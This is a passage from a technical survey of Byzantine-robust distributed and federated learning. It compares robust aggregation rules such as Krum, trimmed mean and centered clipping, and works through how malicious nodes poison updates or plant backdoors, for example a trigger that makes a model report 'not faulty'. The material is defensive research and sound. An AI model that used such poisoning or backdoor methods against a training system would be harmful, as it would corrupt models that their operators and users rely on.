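# Defences against Byzantine behaviour in distributed learning: judging nodes by their messages or by side information

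## Byzantine nodes in distributed learning and the two kinds of defence

In distributed learning, many machines train one machine-learning model together. Each machine, or node, uses its share of the data to compute an update, which is a list of numbers with one change for each model parameter, and sends it to be combined with the others. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google trains next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard this way, and that the bank WeBank does the same for its credit-risk models. The method depends on nodes sending correct updates, but a node that breaks down or that an attacker has taken over can send anything, and whoever combines the updates usually cannot see the data behind them. Research on Byzantine robustness looks for ways to train a good model despite such nodes.

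### One round of training

In the most familiar arrangement a server coordinates the work. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named it federated learning and set out its standard round. The server picks a random fraction of the clients (the usual word for nodes that answer to a server; "workers" is the other) and sends them the current parameters. Each client computes the gradient on its own data, which is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. It may repeat this step many times before it sends its new parameters w back. The server then takes an average in which each client counts in proportion to its number of examples:

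new model = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (nₘ/n)·wₘ

Here nₖ is the number of examples that client k holds and n is the total. If every client takes a single step over all its data, the result is the same as if the clients sent their gradients and the server took the step. The literature on attacks and defences uses both versions, and "update" covers both.

The raw data never leave the clients. This is the privacy argument for the method, but it also prevents the server from checking an update by recomputing it. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that send corrupted updates among the practical problems of a deployed system, but treated them as beyond the scope of their work.

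A round of this kind needs a server that every participant can reach at the same time, a requirement that *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026) notes in comparing it with a serverless alternative. A team of robots on a patchy radio network may have no such server. Its nodes, called agents in this setting, each keep their own copy of the parameters and talk only to their neighbours. Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Distributed Optimization for Multi-Agent Cyberphysical Systems*, write the round for agent i as an average followed by a gradient step:

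c = wᵢᵢ·xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·xⱼ

y = c − γ·∇fᵢ(c)

The agent first mixes its own parameters xᵢ with the parameters xⱼ it has received, using weights w (here numbers, not models) that are non-negative and sum to 1. From the mixture c, it then takes a step against the gradient of its own error function fᵢ, with step size γ. If the result y lies outside the set of permitted values, the agent uses the nearest permitted point instead. With honest neighbours and suitable weights, the agents' parameters converge to a common value that minimises the average of all the agents' errors. Because each agent does its own averaging, each must also defend itself against Byzantine neighbours.

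### What counts as Byzantine

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Several generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger, but some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while the traitors "may do anything they wish", such as telling one general to attack and another to retreat. Lamport and colleagues contrast this with a milder assumption common in engineering, that a computer may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly.

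That milder failure is a crash, which is relatively easy to handle because the receiver can detect it. In the model of *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017), a machine that sends nothing must be faulty, and the server fills in a value of its own. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) has the server count the missing vector as zero. On real phone networks, silence is weaker evidence of a fault, since honest devices lose their connection too. A Byzantine node may also stay silent, but it can instead send a well-formed vector of the right length with false values.

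Honest nodes make errors of a different kind. A client that estimates its gradient from a small random batch of examples gets a noisy answer, but Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest workers' vectors are independent draws whose mean is the true gradient, so the errors tend to cancel as more workers join. Honest updates can also differ because the nodes hold different data. These differences don't cancel as well, since one person's typing, for example, is not a sample of everybody's. A node with unusual data still counts as honest if it follows the algorithm on the data it really has. A Byzantine node's error is not limited in these ways. It can be biased in the same direction every round, or depend on what the other nodes are about to send.

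Papers differ on which nodes count as Byzantine. Blanchard and colleagues gave biases in how data are spread among the machines as a possible practical cause of Byzantine failure, which would make some honest but unusual nodes count as Byzantine. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2023) includes nodes with corrupt data in its definition, alongside machines that misbehave arbitrarily. This extension makes sense where someone has tampered with the data, because the tampering reaches the server through the update. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) accordingly treats data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning.

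The definition of a Byzantine node does not depend on intent. Shejwalkar and colleagues remark that, for the purposes of detection, a deliberate attempt to degrade the model and an arbitrary system failure look the same. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) models a malfunctioning device with one of the standard attacks, in which a node sends the exact negative of its true update.

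### Why one node can move a plain average anywhere

Suppose n workers send vectors V₁ to Vₙ, the server takes their plain average, and the last worker would like that average to equal some vector U of its own choosing. It sends

Vₙ = n·U − (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ₋₁)

and the average is U. The honest vectors cancel, whatever they were. With four honest workers reporting 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for some parameter, a fifth that wants an average of −10 needs only to report −54. Blanchard and colleagues prove the same for any fixed weighting in which every worker's weight is non-zero, so weighting clients by the size of their datasets does not help. The server could of course set the bad worker's weight to zero, but it would first have to know which worker that is.

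Averaging a random selection of the updates also fails if, as Chen and colleagues assume, the attacker can foresee the server's random choices. Even an attacker who cannot predict exactly where the average will land can drag it far off course by sending an enormous vector. Aggregation rules designed to resist this, such as the median or Krum (which selects the update closest to its nearest neighbours), have to give up linear averaging.

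In a network without a server, Yemini and colleagues confine malicious agents to values inside the permitted set, which limits the damage they can do. This limit gives little protection, because the step size γ shrinks towards zero during training and the honest gradients lose influence. An agent that keeps repeating one false value loses none of its influence if its neighbours never reduce its weight.

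Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that much of the literature exaggerates how often malicious nodes take part in training. Attack papers commonly assume that up to a quarter of the clients are compromised, which for an app like Gboard, with around a billion installations, would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1 per cent a realistic ceiling for attackers who can only tamper with data, and 0.01 per cent for attackers who break into devices and write the updates themselves. At those levels plain averaging still trained a usable model. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fell from 86.6 per cent to 85.1 under tampered data and 82.9 under falsified updates. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, it fell from 83.4 per cent to 81.4 and 73.4 respectively.

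These results are consistent with the algebra. If one client in ten thousand is malicious and each round draws fifty, a malicious client appears about once in two hundred rounds, and honest rounds can repair some of the harm in between. A loss of ten points on FEMNIST still seems large for so few attackers. The results are also less reassuring for a group of twenty hospitals, where every member takes part in every round and one bad member is five per cent of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues think falsified updates are unlikely there because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software, but this is a judgement about institutions and does not make the average any less fragile.

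### What the attacker knows, controls and wants

Theoretical work tends to assume a very powerful attacker. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, the Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule, see the vectors that the honest workers propose, and coordinate their own. In the model of Chen and colleagues, they also know all the data in the system and the server's program, and the attacker can seize a different set of machines in each round, up to a maximum number that the server knows. However, the attacker cannot alter the data stored on the machines, and the server is honest. Theoretical work assumes such a strong attacker because a guarantee that holds against it also holds against every weaker one.

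Applied studies usually assume a weaker attacker. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), the attacker has complete control of one or two clients and sees the shared model in every round, but cannot see the honest clients' data. Attackers in federated learning can easily get the model because the server sends it to its clients. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists other ways in which attackers vary, including whether they can take part repeatedly and whether they can change their methods during training. An attack designed with a particular defence in mind is called adaptive. When judging a defence, it matters a good deal whether it has been tested against adaptive attacks, and tests that use only crude attacks such as sign-flipping do not show this.

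Without a server, an attacker can also send different values to different neighbours in the same round, much like the traitorous general in the Byzantine generals problem. Yemini and colleagues allow for this in their analysis.

Attacks can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's overall accuracy or prevent training from converging. A targeted attack, often called a backdoor, introduces a particular error and leaves the model's other behaviour intact. In the aircraft-engine study, the malicious client trains the shared model to answer "not faulty" whenever a certain pattern appears in the sensor readings. A check on clean test data, which lacks the pattern, would find nothing wrong. The algebra above also covers targeted attacks, because the vector U can be a step towards a backdoored model. *CARVY-FL* (2026) takes as its main threat this kind of backdoor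 combined with "model replacement", in which the attacker shapes its updates around the server's aggregation rule to steer the combined model.

The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks is not sharp, since an attack on one common feature of the data may damage nearly every prediction. An untargeted attack can also go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 80 per cent accuracy has no way of knowing that it could have reached 85. Most of the mathematical guarantees in this field concern untargeted harm and ensure that training converges to roughly the right solution. They give little assurance about predictions on a handful of inputs chosen by an attacker, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* reports that defences against untargeted attacks often fail against targeted ones.

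### Two sources of evidence

Yemini and colleagues divide existing defences by the evidence used to judge which updates to trust, a division they admit is coarse. Message-based defences, such as the median and Krum, infer anomalies from the data that nodes send one another. Other defences use side information from the network or from the physical system that the nodes are part of. For example, a robot might compare a neighbour's report with images from its own camera, or examine the radio signal that carried the report.

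*FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar division within federated learning. It separates methods that audit updates statistically from methods that compare them with a root dataset, a small clean dataset held by a trusted party. According to the paper, statistical methods typically assume that most devices are benign, while root-dataset methods assume that someone has obtained the clean data. In FLTrust, its earliest example of a root-dataset method, the server trains on the clean data and scores each client's update against the result. *FL-OA* moves the dataset from the server to an outside auditor, which changes who has to be trusted but keeps the same kind of evidence.

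Zhang and colleagues' category of statistical methods corresponds to the message-based family. Their other category, defences that use a root dataset, is narrower than side information as Yemini and colleagues understand it, because a root dataset is only one kind of side information.

### A test for placing a method

A defence uses side information if its verdict on some node could change even when every message the nodes have sent, in this round and all earlier ones, stays the same. Otherwise, it is message-based. Descriptions such as "trust-based" or "reputation-based" do not show which kind a defence is.

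The method's settings and any random draws must also stay fixed. Krum, for example, has a setting for how many malicious nodes to allow for, and changing it may change which update Krum selects. But this number is not evidence about any particular node, so Krum is still a message-based defence.

Defences that use a node's message history are the easiest to misclassify, because they seem to draw on more than the messages of the current round. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), each worker sends a running average of its past gradients instead of its latest one. Random noise in honest gradients largely cancels over time, but a small push that attackers repeat every round does not, so it becomes easier to detect. The method is still message-based, because all the extra evidence comes from the workers and the server would reach the same verdict given the same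 messages.

A reputation score can belong to either kind of defence, depending on what goes into it. *PIRATE* (2019), a design for learning over 5G networks, weights each gradient by its sender's credit score. If such a score only summarises how a node's past updates compared with everyone else's, it is based on messages. The agents of Yemini and colleagues also keep a running record of each neighbour, but they build it from side information, namely trust observations, which are noisy numbers between 0 and 1 that can come from measurements of the radio signal. Different measurements would produce a different record even if every neighbour had sent exactly the same parameters.

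A server's clean root dataset is side information, provided the data came from somewhere other than the clients. Changing the dataset changes the reference update, and with it every client's score, even if the clients' updates stay the same. If the server had built the dataset from samples that clients sent in, those samples would themselves be messages, and a malicious client could have falsified them.

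When the test is applied to radio measurements, "message" means the data a transmission carries, not the physical wave that carries them. Two transmitters can send identical data while their signals arrive with different power and from different directions, so a defence that uses these measurements can reach different verdicts on identical messages. Some methods combine the two kinds of evidence, for instance by checking the location an agent reports against the direction its signal came from. The reported location is a message, and the agent may lie about it, but the receiver measures the direction itself, so a method that relies on that measurement counts as a side-information defence.

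## Comparing updates with one another at a central server

A server that has only the updates it receives can still train a good model, as long as it can put a limit f on the number of malicious nodes among its n nodes. This is the strongest argument for message-based defence, because the operator does not have to collect clean data, install radio equipment or find an auditor whom everyone trusts. Often the operator only has to change the line of the server's program that takes the average. The guarantees hold whatever the malicious nodes send. Apart from the limit f, which must be below half of n, the modern proofs rely mostly on assumptions that researchers also make about training without attackers.

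These methods work because honest nodes start each round from the same model and pursue the same goal, so their updates should be fairly close together, and because malicious nodes are in the minority. If each update were a single number, the median would be an obvious choice for the middle of the group. But updates can have millions of coordinates, and their middle can then be defined in several ways.

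### Four replacements for the average

The simplest approach treats each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules of this kind. For the coordinate-wise median, the server lists the n values it has received for a parameter, takes the middle one and moves on to the next parameter. For the trimmed mean, it sorts the n values, discards the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest:

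trimmed mean = (sum of the n − 2f middle values) / (n − 2f)

A malicious value can remain after this trimming only if it lies between two honest ones. If it remains, there are at most f − 1 other malicious values, so the f values discarded at each end must include at least one honest value. Both rules work for any f below n/2 and need little computation. With d parameters, the median takes on the order of d·n operations and the trimmed mean d·n·log n, according to *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023).

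The geometric median and Krum treat each update as a single point in d-dimensional space. The geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

geometric median = the z that minimises ‖z − x₁‖ + ‖z − x₂‖ + … + ‖z − xₙ‖

Here ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The plain average minimises the sum of squared distances, and the squaring gives remote points more influence. Without it, a point a million units away pulls on z no harder than a point one unit away. No simple formula gives the geometric median, so the server approximates it step by step, reaching an accuracy of ε in about d·n + d/ε² operations. This rule also works for f below n/2.

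Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues designed, always returns one of the updates it received. The server computes the distance between every pair of updates, then scores each update by its distances to its nearest neighbours and uses the one with the lowest score:

score(i) = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ closest to xᵢ

If the server chose the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, two malicious nodes could control the choice. One would send an enormous vector, moving the average of all the updates far from the honest updates, and the other would send exactly that average. The server would then choose the second node's vector, because the average always has the smallest sum of squared distances. Krum prevents this by leaving the most distant updates out of each score.

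Krum requires n ≥ 2f + 3 and takes on the order of n²·(d + log n) operations. With 1,000 clients and ten million parameters, the server compares about half a million pairs of updates, which takes several hundred times as long as computing a plain average. A common extension, Multi-Krum, averages the m updates with the lowest scores, usually with m = n − f.

The trimmed mean and Krum require the operator to choose a value for f, while the median and the geometric median do not. If the value is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the server discards information from honest nodes.

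### Seven updates worked by hand

Suppose five honest nodes report 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 for a single parameter, and two malicious nodes both report −10. The honest mean is 1.02, but the plain mean of all seven is about −2.13, which would move the parameter the wrong way.

In order, the values are −10, −10, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, so the median is 0.9. With a single parameter the geometric median is the same number. The trimmed mean discards the two values of −10 at the bottom and 1.1 and 1.4 at the top, and averages 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 to get about 0.87. For Krum, n − f − 2 is 3, so each score adds up three squared distances:

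| Update | Three nearest others | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.50 |
| −10 (each) | −10, 0.7, 0.9 | 233.30 |

Krum picks 0.9 by a small margin. The version that Allouah and colleagues analyse counts one more neighbour and picks 1.0. Multi-Krum with m = 5 averages the five honest updates and returns exactly 1.02.

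If the malicious nodes reported minus ten million instead, only the plain mean would change, falling far below the honest values. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum still all give answers below 1.02, because two extra values at the bottom shift the middle of the list downwards. A less extreme false value can do more harm. If the two nodes reported 0.6, Krum would pick 0.7 and Multi-Krum would return 0.76, since 0.6 is close enough to the honest values to score well.

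### One condition for all the rules

Early guarantees were hard to compare, and some relied on strong assumptions. Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum is safe when the true gradient is longer than the typical noise in an honest update multiplied by a factor that depends on n and f. For seven nodes with two malicious, the factor is about 7.3. In the example above, the noise would have to be below about 0.14, but it is about 0.25, so the proof doesn't cover a case that Krum handles well. The condition also gets harder to meet during training, because the gradient shrinks as the model improves but the noise may not. Honest nodes can reduce the noise by using more examples per update, but that takes more computing time. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) complained that such assumptions were often false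 in practice and differed so much between papers that nobody could compare the methods.

Allouah and colleagues proposed a single condition that covers all four rules. The server doesn't know which n − f updates are honest, so the condition has to hold for every set S of that size:

‖output − mean of S‖² ≤ κ · (average over S of ‖xᵢ − mean of S‖²)

The squared error of the output is at most a constant κ, the robustness coefficient, times the spread of the honest updates. This bound does not depend on what the malicious nodes send. If all the honest updates are identical, the spread is zero and the rule must return exactly that update.

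In the seven-update example, the honest spread is 0.054. The squared error is 0.27 times the spread for the median, 0.44 times for the trimmed mean and 185 times for the plain mean. The plain mean's error grows without limit as the attackers move further away, so it has no finite κ. Because κ describes the worst case over all possible inputs, a rule's squared error is usually less than κ times the spread.

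No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose that n − f nodes report 0 and f nodes report 1. If the nodes reporting 1 are all malicious, the honest nodes agree perfectly and the server must return 0. If the nodes reporting 1 are honest and the malicious nodes report 0, the honest mean is above 0, but the server receives the same numbers, so it still returns 0. For 100 nodes with 10 malicious, the lower bound is 0.125.

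Practitioners had long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, but it had no such guarantee until February 2026, when Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues gave the first proof in *Byzantine Machine Learning: MultiKrum and an Optimal Notion of Robustness*. They also tightened the bound for Krum. The table combines their results with those of Allouah and colleagues for 100 nodes, 10 of them malicious.

| Rule | Needs | Operations per round (order) | Proven upper bound on κ |
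|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | f < n/2 | d·n·log n | 0.84 |
| Multi-Krum (m = n − f) | n ≥ 2f + 3 | d·n² | 2.62 |
| Median | f < n/2 | d·n | 5.06 |
| Geometric median | f < n/2 | d·n + d/ε² | 5.06 |
| Krum | n ≥ 2f + 3 | d·n² | 6.56 |

These are upper bounds, so the true coefficients may be lower. Bareilles and colleagues also give lower bounds, so Krum's coefficient in this case lies between 1.20 and 6.56 and Multi-Krum's between 0.50 and 2.62. Because these ranges overlap, the theory makes Multi-Krum's advantage plausible but doesn't prove it. Experimental comparisons going back to the original Krum paper provide better evidence, showing that Multi-Krum is more robust and trains faster.

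### From a bounded error to a trained model

A rule that meets the condition in every round also gives a guarantee about the whole of training. Allouah and colleagues prove that, if honest nodes compute gradients on all their data and the server picks the round in which its combined gradient was smallest, then

‖gradient of the honest nodes' average error‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L·E/T

T is the number of rounds, E is how far the starting model's error exceeds the lowest possible error, and L measures how quickly the gradient can change. G² limits heterogeneity, which is how much the honest nodes' gradients differ. The second term disappears as training continues. If the honest nodes all have the same data, G is zero and the model reaches a point where the gradient of the error is zero, as it would without attackers. Otherwise, an error proportional to κG² can remain however long training lasts.

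Some of this remaining error is unavoidable, since no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)·G². The trimmed mean's coefficient shrinks in proportion to f/n, so it reaches this limit up to a constant factor as long as f is not too close to n/2. The proven coefficients of Krum and the two medians do not shrink this way, but they do if the server first averages each update with its nearest neighbours to counter heterogeneity. When nodes use random batches instead of all their data, a similar guarantee holds on average if they smooth their gradients over time.

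A flat point is not necessarily a good model, and a defence can be perfectly robust and still useless. As Yin and colleagues remark, a server that always outputs zero is immune to Byzantine nodes and learns nothing. They therefore asked how close the trained model comes to the best one when the data are limited. For n machines with N examples each, and for error functions with a single well-defined minimum, no method can have an error below the order of

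(f/n)/√N + 1/√(n·N)

The trimmed mean achieves this rate, and the median does too if each machine holds enough examples. With 100 machines, 10,000 examples on each and 10 malicious machines, both terms of the rate are 0.001. Ignoring constants, the malicious machines add about as much error as random sampling does with a million examples.

These results assume that the noise in honest nodes' updates is reasonably well behaved. Without that, rules that return a central value can fail even when no node attacks. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* gives the example of an odd number of nodes that each report +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1. The same paper reports an experiment on handwritten digits in which half the images came from one class, a quarter from the next and so on. Each node used one image per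 update, so most updates in any round came from the two most common classes. With no attackers, the median and the geometric median reached only 75 per cent accuracy, the combined share of those two classes. The trimmed mean was not limited to this accuracy.

### Many parameters, and Bulyan

The robustness condition sums the spread over all d parameters, so a guarantee that looks independent of d can still be weak for a large model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) instead measures honest noise in the single worst direction. On that measure, the error of the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean can be √d times that of the best known estimators, a factor of 1,000 for a million parameters. However, *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* reports that several of these better estimators need computation on the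 order of d² per round, and doubts whether their gains carry over to actual training.

Large d also weakens Krum. Suppose there are a million parameters, each with honest noise of 0.01. Two honest updates are then about 14.1 apart, because so many small differences accumulate. A malicious update that equals the honest mean everywhere except in one parameter, where it is wrong by 9, is only about 13.5 from a typical honest update. Krum would select it over the honest updates, although the error in that parameter is 900 times the normal noise.

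Bulyan (El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) addresses this weakness in two steps, as *FedGraM* (2025) describes. The server first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly, selecting one update each time, until it has n − 2f of them. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected updates and averages the n − 4f values closest to it. The second step would discard the single wild value in the example. However, Bulyan needs n to be at least 4f + 3, so fewer than a quarter of the nodes can be Byzantine, and it repeats Krum's computationally heavy comparisons.

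### Using earlier rounds

None of these rules uses information from earlier rounds, which limits what they can achieve. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves that any method that does not track who sent what in earlier rounds is left with an error on the order of (f/n)·σ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of the honest noise and μ is the curvature of the error function. The error remains after any number of rounds, even on simple bowl-shaped problems. A server without memory cannot distinguish a small push from the same five nodes every round from noise that falls on different nodes each time.

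The standard remedy is momentum, the technique mentioned earlier in which nodes send running averages of their gradients:

mᵢ(t) = β·mᵢ(t − 1) + (1 − β)·gᵢ(t)

With β = 0.9, the running average covers roughly the last ten rounds. If the noise in honest gradients has a standard deviation of 1, averaging reduces that to about 0.23. A malicious node that adds 0.5 every round still shifts its average by the full 0.5. In a single round, this shift was half a standard deviation and practically undetectable, but after averaging it is more than two standard deviations.

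The running average also lags behind the true gradient, because it includes gradients from older versions of the model. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that the benefit outweighs this drawback. With momentum, honest nodes' messages move closer to one another as training proceeds, so a rule whose error depends on their spread becomes more accurate. When the nodes' data come from the same source, the proof covers a variant of Krum, both medians and the trimmed mean for any f below n/2. In tests on three image datasets, combining momentum with a robust rule worked best, and using either alone did badly under some attacks.

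Centered clipping puts memory on the server as well. The server starts from a reference point v, usually the previous round's result, and moves it towards the new messages, but it limits how far any one node can pull:

new v = v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

No node can move the result by more than τ/n. In the seven-update example, with v = 1 and τ = 0.5, each report of −10 is clipped to a difference of −0.5 from v, and the result is 0.87. When momentum makes the honest messages less noisy, the server can use a smaller τ, which reduces the attackers' influence. Clipping takes about as much computation as the median.

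*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* introduced the rule and tested it on small photographs with 25 nodes, usually 5 of them malicious. The rule came first in almost every experiment. The proof is weaker than these results, because it allows at most about a tenth of the nodes to be malicious and its error bound contains a constant of 4,000. Farhadkhani and colleagues also object that the server must know the size of the honest noise in advance to set τ.

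Momentum is now the leading approach, according to *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024), but it assumes that the same nodes stay malicious. If an attacker releases one node and takes over another, the released node's running average still contains false updates from when it was malicious. Momentum also works better for a group of hospitals, where everyone takes part in each round, than for an app with millions of users, where a phone may join once and not return for months.

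### Limiting influence and excluding nodes

The methods so far limit what malicious nodes can do without identifying them. In the seven-update example, the trimmed mean discards two honest values along with the two malicious ones, and for the next parameter it may discard values from different nodes. Krum leaves out four honest updates without identifying any node as malicious. Multi-Krum with m = n − f discards f updates every round even when all the nodes are honest. The robustness condition allows all this because it only requires the output to be close to the honest mean.

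A server that limits each node's influence without excluding any node never has to make an accusation that might be wrong, but an attacker can use its small permitted influence in every round. Excluding the attacker would end the harm, but excluding an honest node by mistake means losing its data. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* discusses a method by Allen-Zhu and colleagues that tracks nodes over many rounds and removes suspects. It calls permanent removal high-risk, while clearing the list of suspects at intervals makes the results depend heavily on how the operator sets those intervals.

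Belief tracking is a more gradual approach. The server holds a probability that each node is malicious and updates it by Bayes' rule after every round:

new odds = old odds × (probability of this evidence if malicious / probability if honest)

Suppose a node starts with a 10 per cent chance of being malicious, and each round's evidence is 1.5 times as likely if the node is malicious as if it is honest. One round raises the probability that the node is malicious to only about 14 per cent, but ten rounds raise it to about 87 per cent if the rounds are independent.

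*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) builds a defence on this principle. The server measures the direction and size of each update and its effect on accuracy over a small validation set. A neural network, trained by trial and error, then raises, lowers or keeps the node's weight in the average. The validation set is side information, so the full method belongs to both families, but Palit also tested versions without it. The tests used ten clients, and in each round a fifth of the participants were malicious and tried to plant a backdoor.

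The results are weak evidence that the method can detect malicious clients. Over five runs, the model averaged 61 per cent accuracy on small photographs, and the backdoor still worked 41 per cent of the time. The score for telling malicious from honest clients was 0.53, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Removing signals lowered detection further and made the backdoor more successful. Accumulating evidence over many rounds helps only if the evidence differs between malicious and honest nodes. When it is about equally likely from either, the ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1, and the server learns little more from a hundred rounds than from one.

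### How the rules stand now

Most of these rules date from 2017 to 2021 and are now used mainly as parts of longer procedures. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a software library of the current selection, which includes Multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, centered clipping and several newer rules. Bulyan is not among the rules named. Before applying any rule, users can clip the updates or average each with its nearest neighbours, for example, to reduce differences between honest nodes. The library's attacks include simple sign-flipping and versions that adapt to the defence by trying a range of strengths and using the one that moves the server's output furthest from the honest mean.

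In a small example from the library, three honest nodes send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and a fourth sends the negative of their average. The trimmed mean returns (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), which points in roughly the right direction but is 1.5 below the honest average in every coordinate.

*ByzFL* grades a defence by its worst case. It runs every attack on the user's list, records the model's best test accuracy under each, and reports the lowest of these figures. González and colleagues show why this matters in a test of the trimmed mean. With ten honest clients holding very different data and two malicious clients, it did well under one optimised attack and poorly under two others. The measure can still overstate a defence's performance somewhat, because it uses the model's peak accuracy even if accuracy peaks early and then collapses.

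Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, ran a much larger test, with 54,214 training runs on real medical data divided as the hospitals hold them. The heart-disease dataset comes from four hospitals, and the datasets on breast-cancer survival and skin lesions have six members each. With so few members, the conditions on n rule out several methods. Bulyan needs seven nodes to tolerate a single attacker, so it cannot be used on any of the three datasets. Krum and Multi-Krum need five, so they cannot be used on the heart-disease dataset, where the trimmed mean is also identical to the median.

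The defences also differ in how much they harm performance when nobody attacks. The table gives the average scores of the unweighted rules when the server guards against one attacker but there is none.

| Rule | Heart disease (accuracy, %) | Breast cancer (ranking score) | Skin lesions (balanced accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
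| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 79.7 | 44.2 |
| Krum | not possible | 69.0 | 23.2 |
| Multi-Krum | not possible | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Centered clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |

Krum performs poorly because it uses only one hospital's update each round. Centered clipping barely worsens results, which fits its design of shortening unusual updates instead of dropping them.

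When one hospital attacked, the plain average lost 8.8 points on the cancer data and 9.4 on the skin data, while the robust rules lost between 1.5 and 5.5. The robust rules gave no real protection on the heart data, where the unweighted ones ended at 64 to 65 per cent, about the same as the plain average. Part of any such loss comes from the attack and part from the absence of the attacker's honest data. Malkani separated the two by repeating each run without the attacking hospital. When the largest skin-lesion centre attacked, most of the unweighted rules lost 7.5 to 10.4 points from the missing data, which no aggregation rule can recover, and only another 2.3 to 3.8 from the false updates.

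Weighting hospitals by their number of patients, as the standard federated average does, can undo the protection. The largest skin-lesion centre is only one of six nodes but holds 53.4 per cent of the images, so a weighted median returns that centre's values. When that centre sent false updates, the weighted median's accuracy fell by 25 points, to roughly the level of guessing. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum avoided this when the server counted each node equally in choosing which updates to discard, then applied the weights only to the updates that remained.

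Malkani recommends either that arrangement or unweighted centered clipping as the best overall compromise. The evidence for clipping is good but uneven. When the largest region in the cancer data attacked, the damage was 8.7 points with clipping, compared with 3.6 with the median and 5.2 with Multi-Krum. The proof for clipping applies only when at most a tenth of the nodes are attackers. One attacker among six exceeds that limit, so the support for clipping in these groups comes from experiments with small, mostly linear models.

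## Comparing messages in a network without a server

A server compares all the updates at once, so it needs only an honest majority. In a network without a server, each agent receives messages only from its neighbours. Even if attackers are rare overall, they may outnumber the honest agents around one agent. Any false value that agent accepts spreads through its own messages to agents with no attackers among their neighbours.

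Theorists therefore limit the number of attackers in one of two ways. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, assume either at most F malicious agents in the whole network or at most F among the neighbours of any honest agent. They also distinguish a shared radio channel, on which every neighbour receives the same value, from separate connections, which let an attacker send each neighbour a different value.

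### W-MSR

The best-known defence is W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. Its original task is simpler than learning. Each agent starts with a number, and the honest agents must converge to a common number between their lowest and highest starting values. In every round, each honest agent takes these steps:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
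3. Of the values below its own, it discards the F smallest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It replaces its own value with a weighted average of that value and the ones that remain.

Suppose F is 1 and an agent with the value 5 receives 1, 4, 6, 7 and 100. It discards 1 and 100, then averages its own value with 4, 6 and 7 at equal weights to get 5.5. An agent with the value 8 that receives 1, 4, 6 and 7 has no values above its own, so it discards only the 1 and moves to 6.25. A server using the trimmed mean would discard the same number of values from both ends.

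As with the trimmed mean, an agent can keep a false value only if it lies between two honest ones, one of which may be the agent's own, so the range of honest values never widens. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) points out that the agents do this without knowing the layout of the network or identifying who is malicious.

### Which networks are robust enough

Whether the range also shrinks to a single value depends on a property of the network called robustness. A set of agents is r-reachable if at least one member has at least r neighbours outside the set. A network is r-robust if, in every pair of non-empty sets of agents with no members in common, at least one set is r-reachable.

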